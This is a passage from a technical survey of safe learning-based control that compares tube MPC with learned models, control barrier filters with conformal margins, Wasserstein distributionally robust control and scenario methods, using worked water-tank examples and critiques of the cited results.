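Dubied and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six states and two inputs, the forces of its propellers. Near the ground, the air pushes it upwards with an unknown force, and a hill lies between the start and the target. The controller began with 52 measurements, which left little uncertainty near the start, near the target and high above the ground, but much more around the hill. It planned 7.5 seconds ahead in 50 steps and had to keep speed, tilt and propeller force within limits without touching the ground.

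For the same system, the tube computed with the 2018 ellipsoid method of Koller and colleagues diverged after about one second, as errors from the method's linear approximations accumulated. The contraction tube stayed bounded over the whole horizon. A planner using the ellipsoids could have planned less than a second ahead, so in this example the construction of the tube determined whether a long plan was possible.

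Learning during the flight had a smaller effect. The learning controller reached the terminal set 6 per cent sooner than the same controller using only the 52 initial measurements, and its tracking cost was 9 per cent lower. The initial data were already good enough for a safe plan, so learning could only make the flight more efficient. The gain might be larger with fewer initial data or a harder route, but the paper reports only this flight task. The simulation also does not fully test the theorem, because the researchers assumed β = 3 and softened the constraints to help the solver.

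### Using the learned model only for performance

In all these designs, a wrong error band can make the system unsafe. Aswani and colleagues avoid this by giving the planner two models. The first is linear, and its error always lies within a set W that the engineer fixes in advance. The second adds a learned correction to the first. The planner applies the same inputs to both, uses the learned model to predict cost, and checks the limits with the linear model and its fixed tube.

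The fixed tube is easy to compute. If feedback halves every deviation and W allows an error of 0.1 per step, the half-width is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never exceeds 0.2. The proofs of recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction don't depend on the accuracy of the learned model, so the controller can change the model at any time. Because all the constraints are linear, the planner can find a safe plan by linear programming even if the learned model makes the cost hard to minimise, and it can stop before it reaches the best plan.

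Ignoring the learned model when checking the limits can allow a narrower tube. Suppose that g lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and that the learned prediction lies in the same range but is otherwise unreliable. The prediction could be −0.3 when the truth is 0.3, an error of 0.6, so a tube around the prediction would have to be twice as wide as one around zero. The learned model can justify a narrower tube only if it comes with an error bound that the engineer trusts, such as the bands that Dubied and colleagues use.

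For learning, Aswani and colleagues propose a weighted average of past model errors,

prediction = (κ₁Y₁ + … + κ_nY_n) / (λ + κ₁ + … + κ_n).

Y₁ to Y_n are the measured errors of the linear model. The weights κ are larger for measurements taken near the current state and input, and zero for distant ones. The small positive number λ pulls the prediction towards zero where data are scarce. The prediction is a weighted average of zero and past errors, so it stays inside W if W is convex and contains zero and all those errors. It is also smooth, which helps the optimisation.

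If the measurements eventually cover all states and inputs densely and g has a limited slope, the controller converges to one that uses the exact g. But even that controller has to respect the tube computed from W. The design's main drawback is therefore that more data improve the choice among permitted plans but never add new ones.

The researchers tested the separation between safety and learning on a real quadrotor. A Kalman filter learned corrections to the coefficients of the linear model, so the learning was parametric. When they made the filter unstable so that it would learn a wrong model, the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. When the filter worked properly, the quadrotor overshot its target less than with ordinary linear predictive control and could catch ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

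A version that estimated the heat from people, equipment and sunlight used up to 30 per cent less energy to heat and cool a room than the existing thermostat control on warm days, and up to 70 per cent less on cooler days. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning from that of planning. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, which gives a better comparison, the learning controller reached the operating point faster than linear predictive control and performed as well as a planner that had the full nonlinear equations.

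The bound W entirely determines whether this design is safe. Aswani and colleagues suggest that engineers can derive W from the remaining errors of a fitted model, but those errors cover only measured states. For the compressor, they calculated it from the known nonlinear equations and added a safety margin by judgement. The guarantee is lost if W is too small, but making W too large can leave no permitted plan, as in the introductory tank example with a bound of ±0.6.

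If physics gives a reliable and reasonably narrow bound W, the two-model design is the safer choice, because a poor learned model then reduces only performance, not safety. If that bound is too wide to allow a useful plan, the engineer needs a learned band to narrow the tube, and safety then depends on the assumptions behind that band.

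## Checking each input with a margin measured on past runs

An engineer may already have a controller that performs well but has no guarantee, such as a neural network or a set of hand-tuned rules. The engineer can add a safety filter to check each input the controller proposes, instead of replacing the controller with a planner. The filter passes on safe inputs unchanged and replaces any unsafe input with the closest safe one. It uses only the current state and does not search over future steps, so it needs far less computation than a planner, but the engineer has to supply a function that measures how close the system is to danger.

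### The barrier condition

This function is the control barrier function h(x), which is at least zero on the safe states and negative on all others. For the tank, h(x) = 1 − x, the distance between the water and the rim. The filter limits how fast h may fall, allowing a quick fall far from the boundary and none at the boundary.

Let f̂(x, u) be the learned model's prediction of how fast the state changes, and suppose this prediction is wrong by at most r. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the robust barrier condition as

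∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γ h(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each state variable, so the first term is the predicted rate of change of h. The positive number γ sets how quickly h may fall at a given distance from the boundary. The right-hand side is the most that model error can add to the rate at which h falls. If the condition holds throughout a run, h at time t is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value, so h never becomes negative.

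At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem for the proposed input u_nom:

minimise ½ ‖u − u_nom‖² over all inputs u that satisfy the barrier condition.

If the model is linear in the input, this is a convex quadratic program, which a computer can solve while the system is running.

For the tank, treat the pump input and the net inflow as rates per minute. Let the predicted inflow be 0.1, the margin r = 0.2 and γ = 1. The condition is then

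−(u + 0.1) + (1 − x) ≥ 0.2, or u ≤ 0.7 − x.

At level 0.5 the pump may add at most 0.2, the same limit as in the introduction. The filter leaves a proposal of 0.15 unchanged and reduces a proposal of 0.4 to 0.2. The limit falls as the water rises, and at level 0.7 the pump has to stop.

The proof requires the model error to stay below r only along the path the system takes. An error band holds at every state, which is more than the filter requires, so an engineer can try to measure r on complete runs instead.

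### When no input satisfies the condition

Above level 0.7, the condition requires a negative pump input. If the pump can only add water, the optimisation has no solution, so the filter has no input to apply. This may happen because the real system has no safe input, for example when water keeps seeping in and nothing can remove it, in which case more data cannot help. It can also happen when a safe input exists but the model is too uncertain to identify it.

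Most methods assume that a safe backup controller can take over. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, collect data at that moment instead. They learn the system with a Gaussian process, including the effect of the input, and use its error band to compute a lower and an upper limit on the rate of change of h for each input. Their algorithm works as follows:

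1. As long as the lower limit of some input satisfies the barrier condition with a small reserve, use the filter as usual.
2. When no input does, apply the one with the highest upper limit. If the truth is as favourable as the band allows, this input moves the system away from danger fastest.
3. Hold this input for a short sampling time, measure how fast the state changes, and update the model.
4. Return to the first step.

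The optimistic choice guarantees that each measurement is informative. The theory assumes that every state has an input that truly satisfies the condition with a reserve of at least m, and the filter requires half of that. When the algorithm explores, every lower limit is at most m/2 and the highest upper limit is at least m, so the chosen input has a band at least m/2 wide. The information gain limits how often the algorithm can find a band that wide, so exploration ends after a finite number of measurements.

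The system must not reach the boundary, where h is zero, before the algorithm has finished measuring. If h is 0.1 when exploration starts and can fall by at most 1 per second, the system takes at least 0.1 seconds to reach the boundary. The algorithm may need 1,000 measurements, so each can take at most 0.1 milliseconds. The theorem as printed requires a sampling time above a certain limit, but its proof requires a sampling time below that limit. The theorem also assumes known upper bounds on the function norm (B) and on how fast the state can change.

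Capone and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The controller had no prior model of the car and used ten initial measurements only to set the kernel. In the run they show, the controller explored often during the first six seconds. After that, the filter always had a solution. The car kept the required distance for all 100 seconds. A simulated quadrotor needed about two seconds of exploration.

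Both runs used a sampling time of ten microseconds. A real controller would have to measure, update the Gaussian process and choose an input 100,000 times per second, whereas a simulation doesn't have to run in real time. The researchers also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at several sampling rates. At low rates some runs became unsafe, though fewer than when the controller explored with random inputs. The result therefore proves that exploration can replace a backup controller in principle, but a machine with slow sensors still needs the backup.

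### Ranking the errors of past runs

Conformal prediction is a way to set r without a kernel, a function norm or a model of the noise. It works with any learned model, including a neural network:

1. Run the controller n times from independently drawn starting states, and do not use these runs to fit the model.
2. For each run, record the largest model error anywhere along the path.
3. Rank the n errors from smallest to largest, and set r to the error with rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the accepted probability that a new run exceeds the margin.

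With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so r is the 95th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the five highest places, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

A claim of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999, r is the largest error among them. With fewer runs, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the margin is infinite. A run with 10,000 time steps counts as one run, because errors within a run depend on each other. If the sensor takes readings only at intervals, the engineer must also add an allowance for how much the error can grow between readings.

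The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. For about 44 per cent of these sets, the margin covers fewer than 95 per cent of future runs, and for about one set in 40 it covers fewer than 90 per cent. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues choose a higher rank to limit the risk of collecting a set whose margin falls short of the target coverage to δ. With 200 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they use the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st.

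The formula needs at least 150 runs for these values, and about 1.5 million for a 99.9 per cent claim with the same δ. But 2,995 runs are enough for that claim if the margin is the largest error among them, because the probability that they all miss the worst 0.1 per cent of errors is 0.999^2995, just under 0.05.

### How the margin changes the errors

The ranking argument requires the new run to use the same controller as the old ones. But the engineer measures r to put it into the filter, which changes the controller. The new controller takes the system to different states with different inputs, where the model may have different errors. For example, if the tank was half full in all 99 runs, the recorded errors contain no information about a leak near the rim. A filter that uses the resulting margin may still let the water rise that far.

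Hsu and Tsukamoto proposed conformal margins for barrier conditions in 2025. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the engineer fixes the final controller before measuring the errors and that controller satisfies the barrier condition with the margin measured on its own runs.

If those runs are available, however, the engineer can estimate safety by counting violations and hardly needs the margin. If 59 independent runs of the final controller pass without a violation, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of its runs are safe. A conformal margin would be more valuable if it applied to a controller that nobody has run yet, but the ranking argument does not cover that case.

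Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this gap makes every run unsafe. The real system is

dx/dt = −(1 + x) u,

the model predicts dx/dt = u, and the safe states are those with x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. The model is wrong about the direction in which the input acts. A positive u should raise x according to the model but really lowers it. The size of the model error is (2 + x)|u|, so it grows with the input.

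In the calibration runs, the input is always −0.3, each run lasts two seconds, and the starting states are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The real x rises in every run, so all of them are safe. With α = 0.1 and so many runs that chance plays no role, the margin is

r = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9 e^0.6) ≈ 1.34.

The engineer puts this margin into the filter with γ = 0.5, which gives the condition u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The proposed input of −0.3 violates it, so the filter applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x.

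| State x | Input from the filter | Predicted dx/dt | Real dx/dt | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −1.68 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.09 | −1.63 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |

The errors are about twice the margin, so the margin covers none of the new runs instead of 90 per cent. Every run leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds.

A larger margin makes the failure worse, because the filter then requires a larger u at the boundary, which drives the real system out of the safe states faster. With a margin of zero, the filter would apply the larger of −0.3 and −0.5x. This input is never positive on the safe states, so the real x would never fall and the system would stay safe.

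No assumption in the ranking argument excludes a model with the wrong sign, though an engineer would probably notice one in the first test. The calibration runs use a single input value, so they show that the errors are large but not that they grow with the input.

### Limiting each update of the margin

One response is to keep adjusting the margin as new errors arrive. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that such adaptive methods generally give no probability that the controller is safe. Their own method changes the margin in stages and reserves a budget for the additional error that each change can cause.

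They assume a known constant κ (kappa) such that changing the margin by some amount changes the largest error in a run by at most κ times that amount. The engineer runs the controller with the current margin r, ranks the errors to obtain q, and chooses a new margin r′ with

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|.

The last term is the shift budget. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is at least r
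- r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is below r.

Suppose κ = 0.3 and the current margin is 2. If the measured q is 1.35, the new margin is 1.5. Lowering it all the way to 1.35 would not be justified, because a change of that size could raise the errors above 1.35. If q is 2.7, the new margin has to be 3, because raising the margin by 1 could add 0.3 to the errors.

The theorem then applies to the next controller before anyone has run it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, this controller is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of its runs. The proof assumes that the system has no random disturbances, every set of runs draws its starting states from the same distribution, and the filter always has a solution. The budget covers only shifts that the new margin causes, not wear or a changed environment. If κ is below one third, the margin also settles near a fixed value, up to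 the statistical error in q.

The risk δ applies to each update separately. For 95 per cent confidence in all 20 successive controllers together, the engineer would need δ = 0.0025 for each, which doubles the minimum from 150 runs per update to 300.

The repair cannot produce a safe filter for the counterexample. At x = 0 the filter's input equals r and the model error is 2r, so κ is at least 2. The inequality has no solution when κ is above 1 and the measured errors exceed the current margin. The engineer would at least learn that no new margin is justified, if the value of κ is right.

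In the main experiment, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. Near each obstacle, the model error turned the commanded velocity by up to 32 degrees. The researchers made 20 rounds of updates with 200 calibration runs each and tested every controller on 500 further runs. They aimed to cover 90 per cent of the errors.

| Method | Final margin | Runs with errors within the margin | Runs without a collision |
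|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Margin measured once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Margin measured again each round, no shift budget | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Margin with shift budget | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the method with the shift budget reached the target, although its margin was only 6 per cent larger than the margin measured once. But all three margins prevented every collision. The barrier condition is built for an error that points straight at the obstacle, and an error of the same size in another direction does less harm. The maze results are therefore evidence that simpler methods can lose their guarantee, but not that they cause accidents in practice.

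On a simulated pendulum, where the aim was stability, the three methods ended with margins between 0.527 and 0.528. All test runs with these margins were stable, compared with 36 per cent without a margin.

The weak point is κ, which the paper derives from limits on how fast the system, the model and the controller can change. The formula contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the maze, the robot's speed command changes by 0.6 for each unit of distance and a run lasts 12 seconds, so the factor is at least e^7.2, or about 1,300, and the formula gives a κ well above 100. The experiment uses κ = 0.3. The paper also allows κ to be estimated from data, with some loss of confidence, and the true sensitivity may be far below the formula's worst case. The guarantee for the maze still depends on whether 0.3 is an upper limit on that sensitivity.

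### Giving nearby measurements more weight

A single margin for a whole run has to be large enough for the worst point on the path. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) computes a separate margin for each planned state and input. It uses these margins in a model predictive controller instead of a filter, so the controller can choose a route where the model is more accurate.

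One neural network predicts the next state, and a second estimates the size and shape of the prediction error. Conformal prediction then scales this estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the real error. A calibration point at distance d from the planned state and input gets weight ρ^d, with ρ between 0 and 1, so nearby points count more. The new point gets weight 1 and an infinite error. The margin is the smallest value such that errors up to it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight.

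The margin is finite only if the calibration points have a total weight of at least 1/α − 1. In the experiments, the controller plans 15 steps ahead with α = 0.1/15 at each step, so the total must be at least 149. If there are 2,250 calibration points, all at distance 10, their total weight is only 2.2 with ρ = 0.5, and the margin is infinite. With ρ = 0.9, the total is about 785 and the margin is finite, but the controller then relies on errors measured at distant points being similar to those it will meet.

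The theory assumes that the probability of any event involving the errors changes by at most a constant ε per unit of distance. At each step, the guarantee falls by up to 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration points, plus a further amount that depends on the width of the tube. If ε is 0.01 and the average distance is 1, the first loss alone is about 2 percentage points per step, or 30 over the whole plan. The engineer had already accepted a 10 per cent risk at the start, so the guarantee falls from 90 to 60 per cent.

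Like κ, ε is a limit the engineer has to justify, which is hardest in a region without measurements. Even if ε were zero, a risk of 0.1/15 per executed step would leave no guarantee after 150 steps of replanning.

The researchers compared the method with a planner that used no margin and, for the car, with one that used a ball of the same shape everywhere. They made ten simulated runs for each task:

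| Task | Successful runs without a margin | With a ball | With local ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a region with training data | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Car crossing a region without training data | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Quadcopter near a region without training data | 4 | not reported | 8 |

One of the two quadcopter failures with ellipsoids was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. Ten runs are too few to show a difference between the ball and the ellipsoids, but the quadcopter result suggests that the margins help. The margins also increased the quadcopter's average planning time from 63 to 222 milliseconds.

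In the region with training data, the ellipsoids contained the real errors in more than 99.33 per cent of steps, as intended. In another test, the car started outside that region, and its first errors fell outside the ellipsoids. The margins were too small until the controller had added new measurements during the run.

The implementation also departs from the theorem. It leaves out the error from approximating the dynamics as linear, which the researchers found to be small. The measurements it adds during a run depend on earlier ones, although the proof assumes independence. Starting with 2,250 calibration points instead of 4,250 made the ellipsoids wider and let them adapt faster, because each new measurement had more influence.

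## Planning for the worst distribution of disturbances

An engineer may know the law of motion well but not the random disturbances that act on the system. Suppose the tank's net inflow g is known, and the remaining uncertainty is rain, which adds a random amount w to the level every minute. The engineer can calculate each past disturbance by subtracting the predicted level from the measured one. With N records, the empirical distribution gives each recorded value a probability of 1/N.

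A plan that treats this distribution as the true one underestimates the risk of an overflow. If the largest of ten independent records is 0.08, the pump would fill the tank to 0.92. By the ranking argument from the previous section, planning this way has on average a 1 in 11 risk of an overflow. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, call the general problem the optimizer's curse, because optimisation can amplify errors in the estimated distribution. Distributionally robust control instead plans for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which contains all distributions close to the empirical one.

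### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

To define "close", many researchers use the Wasserstein distance. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. For two distributions P and Q, the type-1 distance is

W(P, Q) = the smallest possible average of ‖w − w′‖,

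taken over all ways of moving the probability in P from points w to points w′ so that the result is Q.

The ambiguity set contains every distribution within distance ρ of the empirical one. With ρ = 0.05, it includes the distribution in which every disturbance is 0.05 larger than recorded. It also includes one in which a tenth of the disturbances are 0.5 larger, because moving a tenth of the probability ten times as far gives the same distance from the empirical distribution.

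Suppose a controller has an average loss of 0.4 on the recorded disturbances, and its loss has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The worst expected loss over the set then follows in three steps:

1. For any distribution in the set, some way of moving the records onto it has an average distance of at most 0.05.
2. Moving a disturbance by a distance s changes the loss by at most 2s.
3. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.5.

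This bound is exact if the loss is the largest of several linear functions, the disturbances have no hard limit, and the constant is the steepest slope. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) showed that many such problems reduce to finite convex programs, often linear ones, even though they involve infinitely many distributions.

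The extra term depends only on the slope and the radius. If the controller cannot change the slope, the term is constant and the robust plan is the same as the plan for the empirical distribution. Feedback can change the slope. Suppose the loss is twice the deviation after two minutes, and the pump can correct the first minute's disturbance but not the second's. The correction reduces the slope with respect to both disturbances together from 2√2 to 2, and the extra term from 0.14 to 0.10.

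Limits on the state need a different calculation, because the loss "1 if the tank overflows, 0 otherwise" jumps and so has no Lipschitz constant. Controllers often limit the conditional value-at-risk instead, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. If the average of the worst 10 per cent of levels is at or below the rim, at most 10 per cent of levels can be above it. The extra margin is then the slope times ρ, divided by 0.1. With a slope of 1 and ρ = 0.05, the margin is 0.5, half the depth of the tank.

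The margin is so large because the set allows a tenth of the disturbances to be 0.5 larger. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) uses the type-∞ distance to show this limitation of the type-1 set. The type-∞ distance limits how far any part of the probability may move, so the margin would be only 0.05. But if the true disturbances are normally distributed, no finite type-∞ radius is large enough, because a disturbance can then be arbitrarily far from every record.

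### Choosing the radius

For a guarantee, the radius has to be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. With enough records, a sufficient type-1 radius is

ρ = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2)),

where m is the number of components in the disturbance and is not 2. Zhang, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem*, use this formula to guarantee that the controller's expected cost on new disturbances is at most the worst-case cost computed from the records. The guarantee covers every possible controller at once, so it remains valid after the optimisation has chosen one.

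The radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions because the records have to fill the space of possible disturbances. Halving the radius takes four times as many records for m = 1, 64 times as many for m = 6 and about a million times as many for m = 20. The planner usually needs the joint distribution over its whole horizon, so m is the number of disturbances per step times the number of steps, and each record is a complete sequence of disturbances over that horizon. For the tank, even a 20-minute plan gives m = 20.

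The required radius also depends on the type of distance. Zhang and colleagues state the formula for the type-2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance moved, but it can give far too small a radius when m is below four. Suppose a disturbance is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After 10,000 records, the share of ones typically differs from one half by about 0.005. The type-1 distance is then about 0.005, but the type-2 distance is √0.005, or about 0.07. Halving the type-2 distance takes 16 times as many records, but the formula implies that four times as many are enough.

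The records must also be independent. If 1,000 records come from ten storms and each storm produces 100 nearly identical values, the records contain about as much information as ten independent ones, so the radius for N = 1,000 is much too small.

The formula also requires light tails: the average of exp(‖w‖^a) must be finite for some a above 1 (above 2 for the type-2 distance). Suppose the disturbance is 1,000 in one minute out of every 10,000, on average, and zero in the rest. There is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 records will all be zero, although the true distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from those records. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the size of the average of exp(‖w‖^a), so rare but huge disturbances require a much larger radius. The theorem states only that these constants exist. An engineer who cannot calculate them can tune the radius on held-out data, but the theorem's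 guarantee then no longer applies.

### Learning the shape of the set

The standard set weights errors equally in all directions, although a controller may be very sensitive to some and hardly affected by others. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, replace the distance ‖w − w′‖ with ‖Λ(w − w′)‖, where the matrix Λ gives some directions more weight than others. Their algorithm simulates the controller from many starting states, calculates how its cost changes with Λ, and adjusts Λ to lower the average cost while limiting the risk of violations.

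To keep the guarantee, the algorithm multiplies the radius by the largest eigenvalue of Λ. The new distance is at most that eigenvalue times the old one, so the new set contains the standard set. This holds for every Λ at once, so the algorithm can use the same records to learn Λ and build the set.

They tested the method on a linear system with two states and on an inventory problem with uncertain demand, using only ten recorded disturbance sequences in each case. The table gives average costs over 100 simulated runs.

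| Ambiguity set | Linear system | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 862.8 | 808.48 |
| Shape learned from one starting state | 84.87 | 549.75 |
| Shape learned from many starting states | 46.24 | 397.90 |

For the linear system, learning from many starting states reduced the cost by 95 per cent. The paper's text gives this reduction as 90.2 per cent, but that figure matches the version that learned from one starting state. The standard controller violated the limits in 8 per cent of 500 runs and the learned versions in 7.8 per cent, all below the permitted 10 per cent.

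The source of this improvement is unclear. With the radius from the theorem, the learned set can only be larger than the standard one, so the guaranteed worst-case cost of any given controller cannot fall. The larger set may have led to a controller that happens to do better on average, or the standard set's radius may have suited the task badly. The description of the experiments gives no radius. A comparison with a well-tuned standard set would help distinguish these explanations. Ten records of a ten-dimensional disturbance are far too few for a useful guaranteed radius, so the results are evidence of better performance but not of a useful guarantee.

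### What the robustness costs

Martin and Belgioioso compare the robust controller with an oracle controller, which an engineer could design only with full knowledge of the true distribution. They assume a known linear system, zero-mean disturbances and a cost that is quadratic in the states and inputs. The expected cost then depends on the distribution only through its covariance matrix.

Let b be the largest standard deviation of the records in any direction, and a the smallest true standard deviation in any direction. If the type-2 radius is large enough for the guarantee, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust controller costs more than the oracle by at most the fraction

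2ρ(2b + ρ) / a².

If a and b are both 1, the extra cost is 4 per cent for ρ = 0.01, 42 per cent for ρ = 0.1 and 600 per cent for ρ = 1. Keeping it below 10 per cent requires a radius ρ of at most about 0.025.

The main difficulty is the number of records needed to justify such a radius. In the simulated example, a system with two states runs for five steps. The starting state, disturbances and measurement errors have 15 components in total, although the paper gives 14. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^15, or 32,768, times as many records.

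The simulations used between 50 and 50,000 records and radii from 0.0001 to 2. With 50 or 100 records, a small amount of robustness reduced the true cost because it protected the controller from errors in the empirical distribution. With many more records, the cost rose steadily as the radius grew. At large radii, additional records hardly changed the cost but made the optimisation much slower.

The cost bound held in these simulations, even though the theorem did not apply. The researchers used normal disturbances, whose tails are too heavy for the theorem's assumption, and it requires more records than they could feasibly use. They also estimated that the true distribution often lay outside the set. The bound may therefore be more cautious than necessary, but an engineer who uses a smaller radius for this reason is relying on simulations instead of a proof.

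### Satisfying every sampled disturbance

The scenario approach uses the records without needing a distance between distributions or a radius. Each scenario is one sampled disturbance or, in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), a sequence of disturbances over the whole planning horizon. The engineer looks for the design with the best objective value among those that satisfy the limits in every scenario. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses the approach to find sets of states within which a controller can keep a system whose model is unknown.

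The only decision for the tank is how high to fill it, and the largest sampled disturbance determines that height. The engineer needs 59 scenarios to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of an overflow is at most 5 per cent, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This is the same as the number of successful test runs in the previous section.

With d decision variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem, and removing any of the others leaves the design unchanged. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives the guarantee in terms of the binomial distribution. The risk of a violation is at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ over the scenarios, if

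Σ C(N, i) η^i (1 − η)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. A common simplification, which *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) uses for comparison, is

N ≥ (2d + 2 ln(1/δ)) / η.

For a violation risk of 5 per cent, δ of one in a million and ten decision variables, the simple formula gives (20 + 27.63)/0.05, or 953 scenarios, since ln(1,000,000) is 13.82. The binomial condition requires only 643. For the tank with δ = 0.05, the simple formula gives 160 scenarios and the binomial condition 59, so the simple formula is safe but cautious.

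The parameter δ is the probability of drawing a bad set of scenarios, as *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) explains. It can be made very small without adding many scenarios. In the example with ten variables, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the number of scenarios given by the simple formula from 520 to 953. Lowering the violation risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of scenarios by 50.

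After solving the problem, an engineer can also use the theory to assess the risk without additional test data. The toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) is based on results that link the risk to the smallest group of scenarios that determines the solution.

Neither formula includes the number of disturbance components, and the disturbances may have heavy tails. These are major advantages over a Wasserstein set if the engineer only needs to limit the risk of a violation. But the scenarios must be independent, and the constraints must be convex in the decision variables for each fixed disturbance. A nonlinear learned model often makes them nonconvex. The optimisation also has no solution if a single extreme scenario rules out every design. When the controller replans at every step, the guarantee covers each plan rather than the whole run.

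The scenario guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. A Wasserstein set can allow for a change in that distribution if the maximum size of the change is known. If the distribution of next year's rain may differ from this year's by a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.02, the engineer can add 0.02 to the set's radius.

### A set of distributions or an error band

A set of distributions is the better choice when the disturbances are new at every step and the engineer cares about average cost or accepts a small risk of violation. Suppose rain and evaporation change the level by 0.01 up or down each minute, independently and with equal probability. Without any correction, the worst total after 100 minutes is 1, the whole depth of the tank. But most of the changes cancel, so the total exceeds 0.3 in either direction in fewer than 3 of 1,000 runs. A design based only on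 the limit of ±0.01 has to allow for the full depth, while one that uses the distribution of whole sequences can account for the cancellation and allow for less.

An error band is better when the main uncertainty is a fixed but unknown function. If the model underestimates the inflow at level 0.8 by 0.1, the error recurs every time the water reaches that level, so it never averages out. Like a conformal margin, a set built around errors recorded only at low levels may not allow for the error at 0.8, whereas a Gaussian process band widens there.

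In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) address model errors and random disturbances that act together. They add a feedback controller that keeps the distribution of the real state within a known Wasserstein distance of the distribution the nominal model predicts. The distributions within that distance at each moment form a tube over time, which a planner can use. They argue that methods based on bounded disturbances are too cautious because those methods consider only which values are possible, not how likely each one is.

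An engineer with a learned model can also combine a band with a set of distributions. If the band has a half-width of 0.05 at every measured state, each calculated disturbance is wrong by at most 0.05. Correcting these errors would move the empirical distribution by at most 0.05, so adding 0.05 to the radius of the set covers them. The controller still needs the band for its predictions, and the failure probabilities of the band and the set add up.

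## Choosing the constants on which the guarantee rests

A Gaussian process band widens where there are no measurements, but how far it widens depends on constants that the engineer supplies. The formula for the scaling factor β contains the failure probability δ, the regression parameter λ, the noise constant R, the kernel, and the upper bound B on the function norm. The engineer can choose δ and λ freely, and repeated measurements at one state give a good estimate of R. B is the hardest to justify because no finite set of measurements can establish it, and the theorem no longer applies if B is too small.

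### Why data cannot give an upper limit

Take the two readings from the tank, 0.05 at level 0.4 and 0.15 at level 0.6, and suppose for simplicity that they contain no noise. Many functions pass through both points. The smallest norm among them is 0.79, so the norm of the true g is at least 0.79. If the engineer adds a reading at a level where the regression predicts μ with standard deviation σ, this minimum changes as follows:

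new minimum² = old minimum² + ((reading − μ)/σ)².

At level 0.5, noise-free regression predicts 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.035. If the third reading is also 0.110, the minimum stays at 0.79. If it is 0.25, the minimum rises to 4.1, which means the limit B = 2 from the earlier examples was too low.

The added term is never negative, so adding data never lowers the minimum. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, point out that a norm computed this way is always a lower bound on the true one. Data can therefore show that a value of B is too small, but not that it is large enough.

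An upper limit on the norm has to come from outside the data, and engineers rarely have one. With the squared exponential kernel, fast variation adds far more to the norm than slow variation. A ripple whose wavelength equals one length scale adds about 19,000 times as much as a very slow variation of the same size. A ripple a thousandth of the size of the main variation may therefore be hidden by sensor noise, yet make the norm about 19 times as large.

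Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical expressions for the norm and find none that can be used to calculate it from realistic engineering knowledge. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) likewise tell control engineers that there is currently no reliable way to derive the limit from what they normally know about a plant. Most other kernel methods don't have this problem, because their theory only requires the norm to be finite.

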